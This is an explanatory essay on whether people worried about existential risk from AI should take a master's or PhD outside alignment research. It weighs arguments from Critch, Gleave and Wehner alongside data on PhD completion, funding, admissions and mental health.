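# Should people worried about existential risk from AI take graduate degrees outside alignment?

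## What the choice is and who faces it

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk that AI systems cause human extinction or permanently and drastically reduce humanity's prospects. Some people who want to reduce that risk consider first taking a master's or a PhD in a subject that does not address it, to gain research skill, a credential and contacts. For example, a computer science graduate who wants to work on AI risk might have an offer of a funded PhD on making database queries run faster. The graduate can accept and spend five or six years on databases, or decline and look for a way to start on AI risk now, with little to show beyond a bachelor's degree.

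Alignment is research on making AI systems pursue the aims that their designers or users intend. AI safety is the wider field, which also includes work on evaluation of AI systems, security and governance aimed at preventing AI catastrophes. Direct work means working on AI safety now, in a job, in a fellowship or independently, instead of training for it. The graduate hopes to gain career capital from the database laboratory, meaning skills, credentials, contacts and savings that raise what a person can achieve later. How long it makes sense to spend building career capital depends partly on a person's AI timelines, meaning their probability distribution over when AI will transform the world.

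### Which degrees are in dispute

Some PhD students write a thesis that is itself alignment research. They do direct work while earning the degree, so the degree mostly doesn't delay that work. Others write a thesis in a nearby area such as reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for what it does well. A student might use it to simulate how crowds move through a station. The methods overlap with those of alignment researchers, but the result doesn't advance alignment. Still others work in an unrelated field such as databases, particle physics or neuroscience. The dispute is about theses in nearby areas and unrelated fields. Both count as non-alignment degrees, meaning any master's or PhD whose research does not directly advance alignment.

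The line between degrees inside and outside alignment is not sharp. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers, notes in its review of technical AI safety research that much relevant academic work is not labelled "safety". Its examples include interpretability (working out what goes on inside a trained model) and adversarial examples (inputs built to make a model fail). A thesis can also change direction. Adam Gleave, who heads the AI safety institute FAR.AI and did his own PhD at Berkeley, thinks it is fine for new students to start on other people's projects, including ones unrelated to safety. In *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, Gleave (2024) suggests they then move to their own safety-relevant ideas after the first year or two. Whether the database student could do the same depends on the adviser and the funder, and the offer letter may not include either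 one's terms.

### How a PhD works

A PhD is a research degree, and students are assessed at the end on the research they have done. The US National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, in its *Survey of Earned Doctorates*, counts a degree as a research doctorate if it requires an original intellectual contribution, normally a dissertation, and does not mainly prepare people to practise a profession. Linsefors (2020), in *Should you do a PhD?*, says a PhD is just an entry-level research job. Her physics PhD in Grenoble required very few courses, and she believes programmes in the rest of Europe and in Canada are similar. American programmes usually start with a year or two of courses and examinations, and in some of them students choose an adviser only after that.

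The adviser is normally a professor who comments on the student's ideas and drafts and has a large say in what the student works on. A good adviser can recognize within minutes a dead end that would have taken the student six months to discover, and Gleave considers this the main benefit of a PhD. Advisers vary in quality, however. Linsefors notes that professors are hired for their research, not their skill with people, and the complaint she has heard most is about advisers who never have time. She and Gleave both tell applicants to question a professor's current students before accepting an offer.

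In computing, students publish mostly through conferences, where other researchers review each paper and recommend whether to accept it. A project can run for months before anyone outside the lab reviews it. A dissertation often combines several of these papers. Advisers' names normally appear on most of them, according to a computer science doctoral student who commented on Linsefors' essay, and readers assume that the student did most of the work.

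Most doctoral students in computing do not pay full fees. Of the people who received US computing doctorates in 2024, 84.9% had tuition remission, meaning that the university waived fees, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Computer and information science research doctorate recipients*. Students usually also get a stipend for living costs, which many earn by teaching or working on an adviser's grant. The stipend is much less than the same person could earn elsewhere. 80,000 Hours puts the median pay of a software engineer in the San Francisco Bay Area at $222,000 in 2020. The source of the money also matters. In *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*, a former doctoral student in Germany warns that professors with a grant sometimes hire students for a set project, which removes the freedom that makes the degree attractive.

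That essay puts the length of a PhD at three to seven years, depending on the country. European programmes tend to be shorter because students usually already have a master's. In the United States, the median computing graduate of 2024 finished 5.7 years after starting the doctoral programme, the same as the median for all fields, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Median years to research doctorate, by trend broad field of doctorate*. Counted from the start of any graduate study, the computing median rises to 7.0 years, since nearly three quarters of these graduates had also taken a master's. Their median age at the doctorate was 30.8. A student who starts in September 2027 and takes the median 5.7 years will finish in the spring of 2033.

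Those medians only include people who finished. Someone deciding whether to start also needs to know how many students finish, and the better figures on that are Canadian. *The doctoral degree experience in Canada* (Dale, 2025) uses records that universities submit to Statistics Canada to report how many doctoral students had graduated by each year after they enrolled.

| Years since enrolling | Share who had the doctorate |
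|---|---|
| 4 | 16% |
| 5 | 36% |
| 6 | 52% |
| 7 | 62% |
| 8 | 68% |
| 10 | 72% |

So about half of entrants have the degree after six years, and more than a quarter still lack it after ten. The American evidence is older and shows somewhat lower completion. Sowell, Zhang and colleagues (2008) studied doctoral programmes for the Council of Graduate Schools in *Ph.D. Completion and Attrition*, and Wally Boston's *PhD Completion Rates* reports their headline result as 57% completing within ten years. Because the study was published in 2008, its ten-year rate can only describe students who enrolled in the 1990s. Both figures also combine all fields, from history to engineering, so neither is a forecast for a computing student in 2026.

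Leaving a degree early is not always a failure. The German student decided before enrolling to reconsider partway through, did so, left, and considers it a good decision. 80,000 Hours says leaving is fairly easy if someone learns midway that there is less time than they thought. But Linsefors suspects that a person who drops out will struggle to get a second chance at a PhD, though she says she is very unsure.

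### Admissions and funding in 2026

PhD places in the US have become scarcer. Miller and Smith, writing for the Association of American Universities in *New PhD Admissions Data Show Threat to U.S. STEM Workforce, Breakthroughs, Innovations*, report that major US research universities accepted 15% fewer applicants to doctoral programmes for autumn 2026 than for autumn 2025. It was the second year in a row that the number of new PhD students fell substantially. The 15% figure covers all fields, and the change in computing may have been different.

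Demand for computing PhDs has risen steeply. Departments that report to the Computing Research Association received 29,071 applications from abroad in 2025, up from 15,469 in 2022, and 6,419 domestic ones, up from 4,444. Part of the rise may come from nervous candidates applying to more programmes each. Even so, the entry bar has probably not dropped since 2022. According to *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment* (Rogers-Smith, 2022), an applicant then needed roughly one first-authored workshop paper and one third-authored paper at a major conference for a decent chance at one of the top twenty machine learning programmes.

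Funding is harder to estimate. The 84.9% with tuition remission finished in 2024 and most must have enrolled around 2018, so their terms are weak evidence of what a university will offer an entrant now. But with fewer places available, a graduate who turns down a funded offer this year cannot count on getting another later.

The value of the offer also depends on a person's immigration status. Temporary visa holders earned 57.7% of US computing doctorates in 2024. For someone without the right to work in the countries where most AI safety organisations are based, a university post lasting several years may be the only realistic way to move there, as *Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD* concedes.

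### The master's degree

A master's takes less time than a PhD but can cost more, because students are more likely to have to pay for it. In Canada it takes a little over 2.2 years on average, according to Higher Education Strategy Associates' *New Data on Completion Rates*; a little under two thirds of students finish in about that time, and roughly another fifth finish within four years. Many British courses last one year.

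A taught master's consists largely of courses, while in a research master's the student carries out a substantial project under supervision. 80,000 Hours suggests a master's in machine learning as one way to get the research experience that PhD admissions committees look for. It recommends a research master's because, it says, most machine learning master's courses prepare people for industry. Someone who takes this route spends time on the master's in addition to the years a PhD takes.

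### What the degree is supposed to lead to

The value of the database offer depends on the job the graduate wants afterwards. A research lead generates and filters research ideas and decides how to respond to results. Above all, the job takes research taste, the ability to judge in advance which questions and approaches are worth pursuing. A research contributor carries out projects that others have proposed, and in experimental work needs to be a very good programmer. Rogers-Smith reports that contributors do not need a PhD and that research leads do not strictly need one, though most have one. At the time, DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, required a PhD for its research scientists but not for its research engineers, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave everyone the same job title.

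Rogers-Smith thinks people become research leads largely because of the PhD, which teaches skills that are hard to learn elsewhere. But PhD programmes also select people who were already good at research and might have become leads anyway. Some of the difference between people with and without PhDs could therefore be a selection effect, meaning that it comes from who entered the programmes and not from what the programmes did for them. Gleave similarly says that admissions may partly explain why students with weak advisers often become fine researchers. In April 2022 Rogers-Smith could also name ten people without PhDs who were doing a lead's work and clearly deserved funding, though he added that several of them might still do much better work in five years if they got a PhD.

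Software engineers in AI safety build the tools that researchers depend on, such as the code that spreads a large model over many chips. Experience writing software matters far more for this work than a dissertation. A professor is a research lead who also teaches and trains PhD students, and needs a PhD. The degree matters more for policy advisers, who work in governments and think tanks, than for engineers, but less than for professors. Risto Uuk, commenting on Linsefors' essay, found in an informal search that people with PhDs held nearly 60% of research posts at European think tanks, and a larger share of the senior ones. Linsefors replied that almost half of the researchers therefore had no PhD, and that anyone who wanted such a post should apply directly.

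A graduate who turns down the database PhD has several other places to go:

- **A job in AI safety**, at an AI company or a nonprofit, if they can get one; competition is stiff.
- **A fellowship**, a programme of some months in which an experienced researcher supervises a project; MATS is the best known.
- **Independent research**, on a grant or on savings, usually without a regular mentor.
- **An ordinary technical job** outside AI safety, chosen for how much it teaches.

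People take these options one after another more often than the list suggests. In *You should consider applying to PhDs soon*, bilalchughtai (2024) urged people to apply if they had just finished a programme such as MATS and had no firm plans for what came next. He argued that applying takes little effort and commits nobody to going. Many programmes close applications on 15 December, so many people face the decision every autumn, some before they know whether a job will come through.

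### Where the argument comes from

People interested in existential risk were already debating graduate school in the 2010s, many of them within effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. The mathematician Andrew Critch wrote an essay in favour of it in the middle of the decade. Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher*, published similar advice from Leike, then on DeepMind's safety team. He recommended a machine learning PhD because the field most lacked people with that training or equivalent experience, and DeepMind wanted to hire them to work on safety. The database student has the same plan in mind, which is to learn to do research first, on any topic, and then apply that skill to safety.

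The argument resumed in March 2024 in the forum thread under Gleave's essay, which urged more newcomers to AI safety to take PhDs. One commenter defended the essay against the complaint that little time might be left, but added in brackets that people motivated by existential risk should generally not do PhDs that don't contribute directly to alignment.

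## The case for a degree outside alignment

In *Deliberate Grad School* (2015), Critch argues that a self-driven student can use a PhD to deliberately build skills and contacts, and may get further that way than by many other routes. He was responding to friends worried about existential risk, who often told him that graduate school was a waste of time and that anyone who wanted to do good should practise the skills they needed directly, outside an institution. He agrees that a PhD won't make anyone useful by itself and that graduate school doesn't suit everyone. But he asks people tempted to dismiss the idea to picture the most useful PhD they could reliably arrange for themselves before deciding.

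Critch valued the PhD mainly for its freedom, while Gleave, writing nine years later, valued it mainly as a place to learn judgement from experienced researchers. These arguments lead students to look for different kinds of adviser, and they differ in how strongly they support writing a thesis on databases.

### Freedom and how to use it

Critch's first tip is to pick a flexible programme. He wrote that students in mathematics, statistics, philosophy and theoretical computer science tend to have a great deal of free time, provided they can pass the early qualifying exams without too much study. Biology and chemistry are less flexible, because laboratory work can take long hours however clever the student is. He didn't discuss databases, but students in that field build large software systems and measure how fast they run, so their schedules may be closer to a chemist's than a mathematician's.

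He preferred a thesis directly about something important, and AI safety was one of his two favourite examples. If that isn't possible, he suggested choosing a related topic that more people work on, to make contacts, and learning about anything else in one's spare time.

Most of Critch's other tips are about using the freedom well. Teaching calculus to undergraduates is practice at winning over people who aren't particularly interested, which he found useful when he later presented unfamiliar safety research. Running a seminar for fellow students is practice for running a conference, and several organisers of an early AI safety conference in Puerto Rico were graduate students. A student can also go to talks in other departments, as he did in cognitive science and neuroscience, and copy the habits of productive researchers. He learned from his adviser, Bernd Sturmfels, to pass a draft quickly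 back and forth with a co-author instead of agonising over each revision first.

He also reminded students that they can leave academia after graduate school. Professors run graduate schools, so becoming a professor looks like the natural next step. Future professors usually do a postdoc (a temporary research job) first, and students who want a good one may avoid important but unfashionable topics.

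Critch's main evidence was his own career. His PhD was in algebraic geometry, a branch of pure mathematics, according to MATS's short biography *Andrew Critch*. In his spare time as a student, he co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning. Alumni of those workshops later created the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risk, and secured $10 million from Elon Musk for AI safety research. Critch says a nine-to-five job or a start-up would never have let him volunteer for weeks at a time. After graduating, he turned down his first-choice postdoctoral post, traded stocks to earn money to donate, and then joined the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk. He regrets only that he didn't rule out the postdoctoral post sooner, because he might then have done more valuable work during his PhD.

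Critch's career shows what a PhD outside alignment can lead to, but it is weak evidence about the usual outcome. Someone who founds an organisation as a student might well have founded one while working an ordinary job, though more slowly. The achievements Critch lists came from what he did alongside his thesis, so they support his claim about free time but don't show that research in algebraic geometry trained him for research on AI.

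Commenters on the forum copy of *Deliberate Grad School* doubted that students have so much free time. One, eli_sennesh, had never seen anyone in a rigorous programme who had plenty of free time and also passed the exams without heavy study. A Stanford computer science student answered that the exams there took at most two weeks of preparation, and that a fellowship left him free to work on whatever he liked. At the University of Buffalo, a former student took four courses a semester for the first two years, taught at least one more, and studied for seven exams, two of them 24 hours long. Only two professors in the department had grants, few students did research before their third year, and the average computer science PhD took eight years. The former student did some research of his own anyway, but had to throw it out because no professor was interested enough to advise him.

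Eli_sennesh's explanation was that a rich department can afford to keep its students and so sets easy exams, while a poor one uses exams to get rid of some. These are a few people's recollections, but they suggest that the freedom Critch describes is mostly found at well-funded universities, which are also the hardest to get into. For the database student, the university and the funding terms probably matter more than the field.

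### Learning first, contributing later

Critch later gave more specific advice in an email, which a correspondent published with his permission as *Critch on career advice for junior AI-x-risk-concerned researchers*. He was uneasy about telling people who care about AI safety to go into capabilities research, meaning research that makes AI systems more powerful. He mainly feared that they would feel pressure to pretend, to themselves or others, that their ordinary work was relevant to safety. Companies and departments would then fill up with people known to be concerned, and everyone would feel safer than they should. He was less worried that these people would speed up AI a little or fail to change their employers' culture.

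Critch had seen this in other fields too. Some environmentalists, he wrote, study the roots of one arbitrary species of tree and tell themselves that they are working on climate change. Some political scientists extend an obscure theorem about voting and count it as work on nuclear war, though they don't expect anyone to use the result. Critch had no objection to society paying for such research, as long as people call it intellectual development and don't count it as progress on the problem.

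His remedy was to separate career growth from contributing to safety, and to start with career growth. Students should first get into a good graduate school for AI research and choose work for what it teaches them about safety, which is enough to justify their earliest papers. Once they know enough to contribute, they should turn to research that other people in safety would find useful and start asking what effect it would have. Because he saw early work as a way to learn, he also exempted very junior researchers from his worry about capabilities research, as long as they were using it to improve their skills for later work on safety.

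A commenter objected that people who spend their early careers absorbing knowledge get no practice at producing it. He had known students who were extremely good at learning material but got completely lost when they had to find a new problem. But Critch had already allowed that students may learn by producing papers, even papers of little value to anyone else.

Critch's advice partly supports the database student, because it justifies years of work that do nothing for safety, provided the student is honest that they are training. But Critch was recommending graduate school in AI, and he judged a piece of work by whether it would help that particular student understand safety better. A thesis on faster queries, chosen because the offer came with funding, probably fails that test unless the student can say what it will teach them.

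### Learning to judge ideas

Gleave's 2024 essay is only about training to be a research lead. He says a PhD isn't the best preparation for most roles in AI safety.

He starts from the premise that few people can develop a convincing AI safety research agenda of their own and teach others to do the same, though the field also needs managers and engineers. He adds that this shortage matters much less if the current approaches to safety are more or less enough. In that case, the most valuable work may be to carry them out on a larger scale, and new agendas would add little.

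The skill is hard to acquire. He thinks people have to develop it by working on a variety of projects and finding out which ideas fail, and that nobody gets it by setting out to be an ideas person. Strong programming helps because a fast programmer can try more ideas, but they still have to learn from the results.

Research results come slowly. At six months per idea, a person working alone gets about ten answers in five years. A student who brings one idea to a mentor at each of forty weekly meetings a year gets two hundred in that time, along with the reasoning behind each one. Gleave recommends learning to predict what many good researchers would say, including other professors, postdoctoral researchers and senior students. At some point the student will start to disagree with the adviser, which Gleave takes as a sign of becoming a research lead.

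However, a mentor's answer is only a forecast, and a student who heard two hundred forecasts from a mentor with poor judgement would mostly learn poor judgement. Gleave accepts this and says it matters enormously where a person does the PhD.

Gleave thinks a PhD is the most likely place to find a mentor, money and autonomy together. An adviser's reputation depends partly on how well their students do, so advisers have a reason to help. Funding and a moderately supportive environment are close to guaranteed for three to five years, long enough to try two or more ambitious agendas that might fail. The pressure to publish teaches students to write for machine learning researchers outside the safety community, whom safety researchers need to persuade. Research engineers at AI companies usually learn faster than PhD students how to carry out projects, but managers often set the agenda. He says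 that safety nonprofits often have fixed agendas too, and that many of their staff are too junior to be good mentors.

Gleave doesn't resolve a tension in this list between freedom and feedback. An adviser who leaves students alone gives them the most freedom but little feedback. The conflict is worse for students outside alignment. An attentive database professor gives weekly feedback on ideas about databases. An inattentive one may let the student work on alignment, but then nobody is judging the student's ideas.

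### How far Gleave's argument covers work outside safety

Gleave thinks a student can work outside safety in the first year or two, because at that stage they mostly need frequent, detailed comments on code, experiments and writing. A junior professor, a postdoctoral researcher or a senior student with time to spare can give those comments on almost any project. Gleave advises the student to read about safety during this time, keep a list of ideas and write up the best in a page or two each. He suggests asking safety researchers whether an idea would help if it worked, and other AI researchers whether it could work. The student can then move to safety research, starting with ideas from the list that the adviser also thinks are strong.

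Gleave's argument depends on the later turn to safety, because he concedes that a PhD trains people very well to predict how a project will turn out and to make ideas work, but teaches them very little about whether the outcome matters for safety. Students whose professors or classmates care about alignment may learn that in the department. Everyone else has to learn it at safety conferences and workshops, in shared offices with safety researchers, or through internships. Gleave also thinks that working as a machine learning engineer at a top safety nonprofit is probably better than a PhD at a low-ranked programme where nobody works on safety.

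Gleave was more favourable to theses on other topics in an earlier guide, *Careers in Beneficial AI Research* (2020), which he wrote as a doctoral student. He told applicants to give a programme's quality more weight than the chance to work on topics they consider important, because students often change topics once they know a field better, and only the top universities have professors across the whole of AI. The quality of the other students matters too, because much of a PhD's value comes from conversations with them, and published papers are not enough to keep up in fast-moving areas. If no top group made an offer the first time, he thought it was probably worth spending a year or two gaining research experience and applying again.

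According to the guide, a PhD is long enough for the research itself to do substantial good, which favours a thesis on safety. But students are usually much more productive at the end than at the start, so it may be better to put learning first. Even so, Gleave strongly encouraged students to work on beneficial AI at least part-time. He expected most advisers to allow this, especially in the later years, and told applicants to check before accepting an offer.

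He wrote that people disagree about how well ordinary machine learning research prepares someone for safety research. If transformative AI comes soon, it will probably resemble current systems, and expertise in current methods will be very useful. If it comes much later, general competence as a researcher matters more. By that reasoning, a machine learning thesis has an advantage on short timelines, while a thesis on databases or particle physics looks better on long ones, when the student would also have more years to use what they learned.

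### Compared with independent research

For many people, the realistic alternative to a PhD is working alone on a grant. bilalchughtai argued that a PhD offers about as much freedom as independent research and much more support. Students get an adviser, who may be anything from very helpful to harmful, but they can choose who it is. They also get computing power, a ready-made group of collaborators and an income for several years. Independent researchers rely on short grants, which he reported had become significantly harder to get. He thought even a PhD outside the top programmes might be better than independent research for most people, though he told readers not to do one without funding.

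Gleave objects to independent research mostly because it is isolating. He says working alone is bad for motivation, and compares it with starting a company, where even unusually determined founders are strongly advised to find a partner. He thinks most people need at least an hour of mentoring every other week, and that comments on a document every three months are unlikely to be enough. He makes a partial exception for fields such as interpretability, where experiments can give quick results and the lack of a mentor may matter less.

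Both comparisons assume a student who can work on their own ideas. A student hired for a professor's fixed database project lacks an independent researcher's freedom and gets support for the wrong subject. They would still have an income, research training and the company of other researchers. That could be better than two years alone with no mentor and an uncertain grant, but it is a weaker claim than bilalchughtai's. He took no strong position on whether people with other competitive options should do a PhD, though he stressed that students can leave if something better comes up. Neel Nanda, who leads a safety team at Google DeepMind, also stressed this in an interview with Wiblin.

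The sceptical essay *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* gives one argument for a PhD in any subject. A safety organisation that turns down one applicant usually hires another who cares about safety, whereas a PhD place might otherwise go to someone with no interest in it. Taking a safety job might therefore only displace another researcher, while taking a PhD place may add one to the field, provided the student later moves into safety. A commenter under the essay also called a PhD the easiest source of research funding for anyone who doesn't already have one, though the recent cuts in American admissions have probably made that less true.

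### What depends on the adviser

A PhD teaches students good research habits even without an outstanding adviser, Gleave argued in reply to a commenter who complained that many PhDs teach bad methods. Students learn to compare a new method with a simple existing one, repeat an experiment from several random starting points, and report how uncertain the result is. He often finds these habits missing from safety research by people with neither a PhD nor a close mentor. A database laboratory would teach this kind of careful measurement, but a mathematics department probably wouldn't. According to *Advice for entering AI safety research*, a forum post, a project can also give beginners valuable experience even if it doesn't involve AI safety.

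Whether a PhD improves research taste is more disputed. In *What's the causal effect of a PhD?* (2022), a forum thread, one person argued that it depends entirely on the adviser's taste and availability. He guessed a 70% chance of improvement given a suitable adviser and 20% without that assumption. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, put it at about 95% in both cases for a new graduate student starting at Berkeley, the university he knew best. He suggested that students also learn from each other's comments and from trying many ideas quickly and seeing what happens. His figure was for any improvement at all, which is a low bar for several years of research, and many research jobs would also meet it. Someone else in the thread said people could learn most of these skills in other settings with less suffering.

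Shah was talking about Berkeley, and Critch and Gleave both took their PhDs there. According to a reply under bilalchughtai's essay, Berkeley has historically had the largest concentration of people thinking about existential risk from AI. A student there could write a thesis on something else and still hear safety researchers argue about which results matter. A student at a university without such researchers would miss that, so the experience of these three may have depended as much on Berkeley as on the degree.

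The arguments also depend on the adviser in different ways. Critch's requires an adviser who tolerates outside interests and a programme that leaves time for them. To get the training in execution that Gleave describes, a student needs frequent, competent comments, though not necessarily from the adviser. His later turn to safety requires an adviser who will accept safety-relevant ideas as part of the thesis, which a database professor on a database grant may be unable to do even if willing.

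Advisers who take safety seriously used to be rare. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer for *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, now calls safety research a "super, super hot topic" in computer science. That should make it easier to turn to safety partway through a degree. But students can also find an adviser for a safety thesis more often, which removes one of the old reasons for accepting a thesis outside safety. Saphra adds that academia has no lack of students, so competition for those advisers is probably stiff. The case for the database PhD is strongest for someone who has tried and failed to get a place with a safety adviser, and whose offer comes from a strong department with a professor who allows work on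 the side.

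## The case against a degree outside alignment

People who would advise the graduate against the database PhD disagree about what to do instead. Some recommend a PhD with an alignment thesis. Others recommend a job or fellowship in AI safety, and think most people who can get one should not do a PhD at all.

### Only with an alignment thesis

In the 2024 thread under Gleave's essay, the commenter who advised people motivated by existential risk against PhDs that don't directly contribute to alignment gave no reasons, but others did. One pointed out that PhD students spend most of their time on research, so those who work on AI safety, such as Stephen Casper, give up little by enrolling. Someone who takes a PhD in an unrelated field, or only to build skills, gives up much more, because they could have spent those years at a safety organisation.

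Suppose a graduate has funded PhD offers in databases and alignment, with equally good advisers, and either PhD would take the median 5.7 years. Both would teach them to plan experiments, write papers and answer reviewers, but the alignment PhD would also produce several years of alignment research. The database PhD would need another advantage to make up for that, such as a much stronger university.

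Few people get to choose between two such offers. Another commenter worried that many of the academics willing to supervise safety theses were leaving for industry. A graduate with only the database offer has to compare it with a job, a fellowship or another round of applications.

One commenter in the thread, who has a PhD in cognitive psychology and neuroscience, was blunter, writing that unless the PhD is in AI safety, the student has "just wasted most of 5 years" on work that is only loosely relevant. The commenter said students spend less than 1% of their working time practising how to develop and evaluate research programmes. They thought their own PhD was probably worth it, but because of what they studied rather than what they learned about doing research.

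The 1% is a guess, but it is closer to Gleave's account than it looks. Five years of full-time work is about 10,000 hours, so 1% is 100 hours. Gleave's two hundred weekly meetings would also take 100 hours at half an hour each. The disagreement may therefore be about whether those 100 hours justify the other 9,900, rather than about how students spend their time. That question hardly arises for a student with an alignment thesis, who spends the other hours on alignment too, but it does for the database student, who spends them on databases.

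The same commenter suggested recruiting more people who already have PhDs into AI safety. That is compatible with telling new graduates not to start a PhD. A physicist who has finished a doctorate can't get those years back and may as well use what they learned, while the database student can still decide how to spend that time.

The rule against theses outside alignment is too strict for a student who turns to safety early in the PhD, as Gleave suggests. Such a student loses only a year or two, provided the switch happens.

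### Direct work instead of any PhD

Jan Wehner, the former doctoral student who wrote *Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD*, thinks people should be wary of alignment theses too. He was writing one himself at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany, according to ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers. It was on representation engineering, which involves finding directions in a language model's internal activity that correspond to concepts and using them to steer the model. He published at major conferences before he left, and now works for IAPS, an AI policy institute. He says his advice comes partly from experience and partly from other people, and that he is less confident it applies outside Germany.

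Wehner's first complaint is that students can spend a year on a paper that has no effect. He thinks very few academic papers affect the world. Some are about problems that don't matter in practice, and others never reach the people who could use them. Researchers at a company can use their own solutions. He makes an exception for fundamental research, which is supposed to help with later breakthroughs and which nobody expects to use immediately.

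Wehner is giving his impression and didn't count papers. If he is right, though, the database student gives up less than the commenters under Gleave's essay assumed. An alignment paper that nobody uses does no more for safety than a paper on databases, so the training would be the main reason to do either PhD. But a few alignment papers probably matter a lot, and a student who works on databases has no chance of writing one.

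Academics also find out late which problems are urgent. Wehner writes that people inside a company hear immediately about new safety issues and about what evidence would convince decision-makers. Academics may invent a problem, convince themselves it is important, and spend years on it. When they hear a new idea, many first ask whether it would make a popular paper. The database student finds out even later, because their colleagues have no reason to follow safety research.

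University researchers also mostly lack the computing power to train the largest models, and they can't look inside the most advanced ones that companies keep private. In the comments, Wehner called this "a medium-sized deal". Academics can often test an idea on a small model, with around seven billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training), but then someone with a bigger budget has to like the result enough to try it at scale. Computing power matters less for interpretability, building benchmarks, theory, and red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses. Even so, Wehner regularly dropped experiments because he didn't think he had enough computing power.

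Students can also choose a problem that stops mattering before they finish. Bhalgat warns in *Should You Apply for a PhD in AI (2025-26)?* that a large general model may solve a four-year problem halfway through the doctorate. He advises students to pick questions that will stay relevant, such as how to evaluate systems or keep them safe. An obsolete topic matters less to a student who only wants research training than to one who hopes the thesis itself will be useful. The database student also largely avoids the computing problem, because learning to run a careful experiment on queries doesn't require a frontier model.

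### Feedback and lock-in

Wehner thinks much less of the weekly meeting with an adviser than Gleave does. He thinks it is often the only help the student gets, and the supervisor may not be an expert in the student's area. In his view, the real test of an idea still comes months or years later, when other people publish or adopt the work or don't. He thinks people in companies and nonprofits typically see a manager more often and have a team to learn from. But he adds that a great mentor matters more than the type of institution, and Gleave would probably agree. A student with a great database professor and a poor offer from a safety nonprofit may learn more from the professor.

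Wehner's last complaint is that a PhD locks people in for years, a long time for anyone who expects transformative AI soon. bilalchughtai stresses that students can leave, and adds that those who stay can visit other laboratories or work from a city with many safety researchers. But he warns that dropping out may upset the adviser and harm the safety community. An adviser whose last safety-minded student left after a year may hesitate to take another.

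Wehner left his own PhD and thinks many more people should leave theirs. He says he has seen students who should quit but don't, partly because quitting feels like failing or letting people down. The freedom to leave only helps students who would use it. Wehner had planned a review before enrolling, and when he reached it, he noticed that he was unhappy and unproductive and no longer believed his work would have an effect. The database student could also plan a review and write down in advance what would make them leave, such as a job offer from a safety team.

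### When Wehner would recommend a PhD

Wehner thinks a PhD can still be the best path for some people, and he lists good reasons to do one. It can develop research taste, which Gleave also emphasises. It can help with some careers outside universities as well as inside them, since it can add credibility in AI governance and help with promotion in some organisations. Some people may also lack better options, since he says middling to good PhD programmes are often easier to get into at first than safety jobs.

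Some of these reasons apply to the database student better than others. A student hired to carry out a professor's plan won't develop much taste, because they won't be choosing the ideas. The doctorate would still qualify them for academic posts. Their strongest reason is the lack of better options, but only if they have tried to find some.

He also lists bad reasons to do a PhD. One is the belief that machine learning researchers need a PhD. Another is having no other plan, since university can make a PhD look like the natural next step. A third is having enjoyed a master's thesis. This is some evidence that a student would enjoy a PhD, but a PhD is longer and often has a different supervisor and topic.

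The commenter who called a PhD the easiest research funding to get thought the essay gave the wrong default. They argued that anyone who wants to do research should take a PhD if they can get one, choose their topics cleverly, and attend fellowships and training while enrolled. They agreed with Wehner that many students mainly want to stay in a familiar place, and suggested working in a normal job first to find out whether that is the motive. They also advertised their own doctoral training centre at Lancaster University, so they have some stake in the question.

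The database student would gain less from this funding, because it would pay for database research and leave alignment work for evenings and holidays.

### Mental health

One commenter under Gleave's essay said that almost everyone they knew who avoided a PhD did so for personal reasons or because of AI timelines, and rarely because they doubted the training. The commenter listed low pay, depression and advisers with little incentive to help. They also said the best programmes are so competitive that a student may have to spend much of their undergraduate degree on research to get in.

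Most of the evidence on depression among PhD students comes from surveys, which may overcount or undercount unhappy students depending on who chooses to answer. As Lund University's *PhD studies may trigger mental health problems* explains, a survey taken at one moment also can't show whether the PhD caused the problems or whether people with earlier problems were more likely to start one.

Bergvall, Fernström and colleagues (2025) got around both problems by using medical records. *The impact of PhD studies on mental health* examined prescriptions of psychiatric medication for all PhD students in Sweden. It covered everyone who started between 2006 and 2017, according to an abstract by Ranehill, Bergvall and colleagues for a talk on the study. Before the PhD, future students took medication at about the same rate as similar people with a master's degree. After they started, the rate rose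 each year, and by the fifth year it was 40% higher than before the PhD, according to the 2024 working paper. It fell noticeably after the fifth year, about when the average student finishes.

The 40% increase is relative, so if 10 in every 100 students had taken medication beforehand, 14 in every 100 would be taking it by the fifth year. *The Impact of PhD Studies on Mental Health*, a version of the paper from the University of Gothenburg, reports that PhD students took more medication than comparable people with a master's but less than a matched sample of the general population.

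A second Swedish team, Keloharju, Knüpfer and colleagues (2024), reached a similar result using diagnoses as well as prescriptions. *PhD Studies Hurt Mental Health, But Less than Previously Feared* found that about 7% of PhD students received medication or a diagnosis for depression in a given year, and about 5% for anxiety. Those rates are less than a third of earlier survey estimates, partly because many people with symptoms never see a doctor. After the team adjusted for such differences in method, its rates were still only 43% of the earlier estimates for depression and 72% for anxiety.

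Keloharju and colleagues also compared changes in students' health after they started with changes over the same period among peers who didn't go to graduate school. The students did worse, and the whole difference developed during the PhD. In a column about the research, Tåg, Keloharju and Knüpfer (2024) describe PhD students as only slightly more vulnerable than the general population. This differs somewhat from the Gothenburg version, where students did better than the general population, but the teams used different measures and may have chosen their comparison groups differently. More importantly, both teams found that students got worse after they started.

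The PhD itself probably harms some students' mental health, but much less often than the surveys suggested. Both studies are Swedish and cover every field, and conditions for a computing student in the United States may be better or worse. Neither compares PhD students with people doing AI safety work. Gleave thinks, from what he has seen, that independent researchers and staff at some alignment nonprofits may be no happier than PhD students, while people in more structured jobs are often happier. He enjoyed his own PhD and blames many of its difficulties on open-ended research, which anyone who wants to become a research lead has to do somewhere. So the evidence counts against the database PhD mostly when the alternative is a structured job, and less when it is working alone on a grant.

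### Speeding up AI

A machine learning PhD outside safety might also do direct harm. A student who finds a cheaper way to train large models helps powerful AI systems arrive sooner, which leaves alignment researchers less time. This is little concern for someone writing a thesis on database queries, but it matters more for graduates who accept a machine learning PhD because they couldn't get one on alignment.

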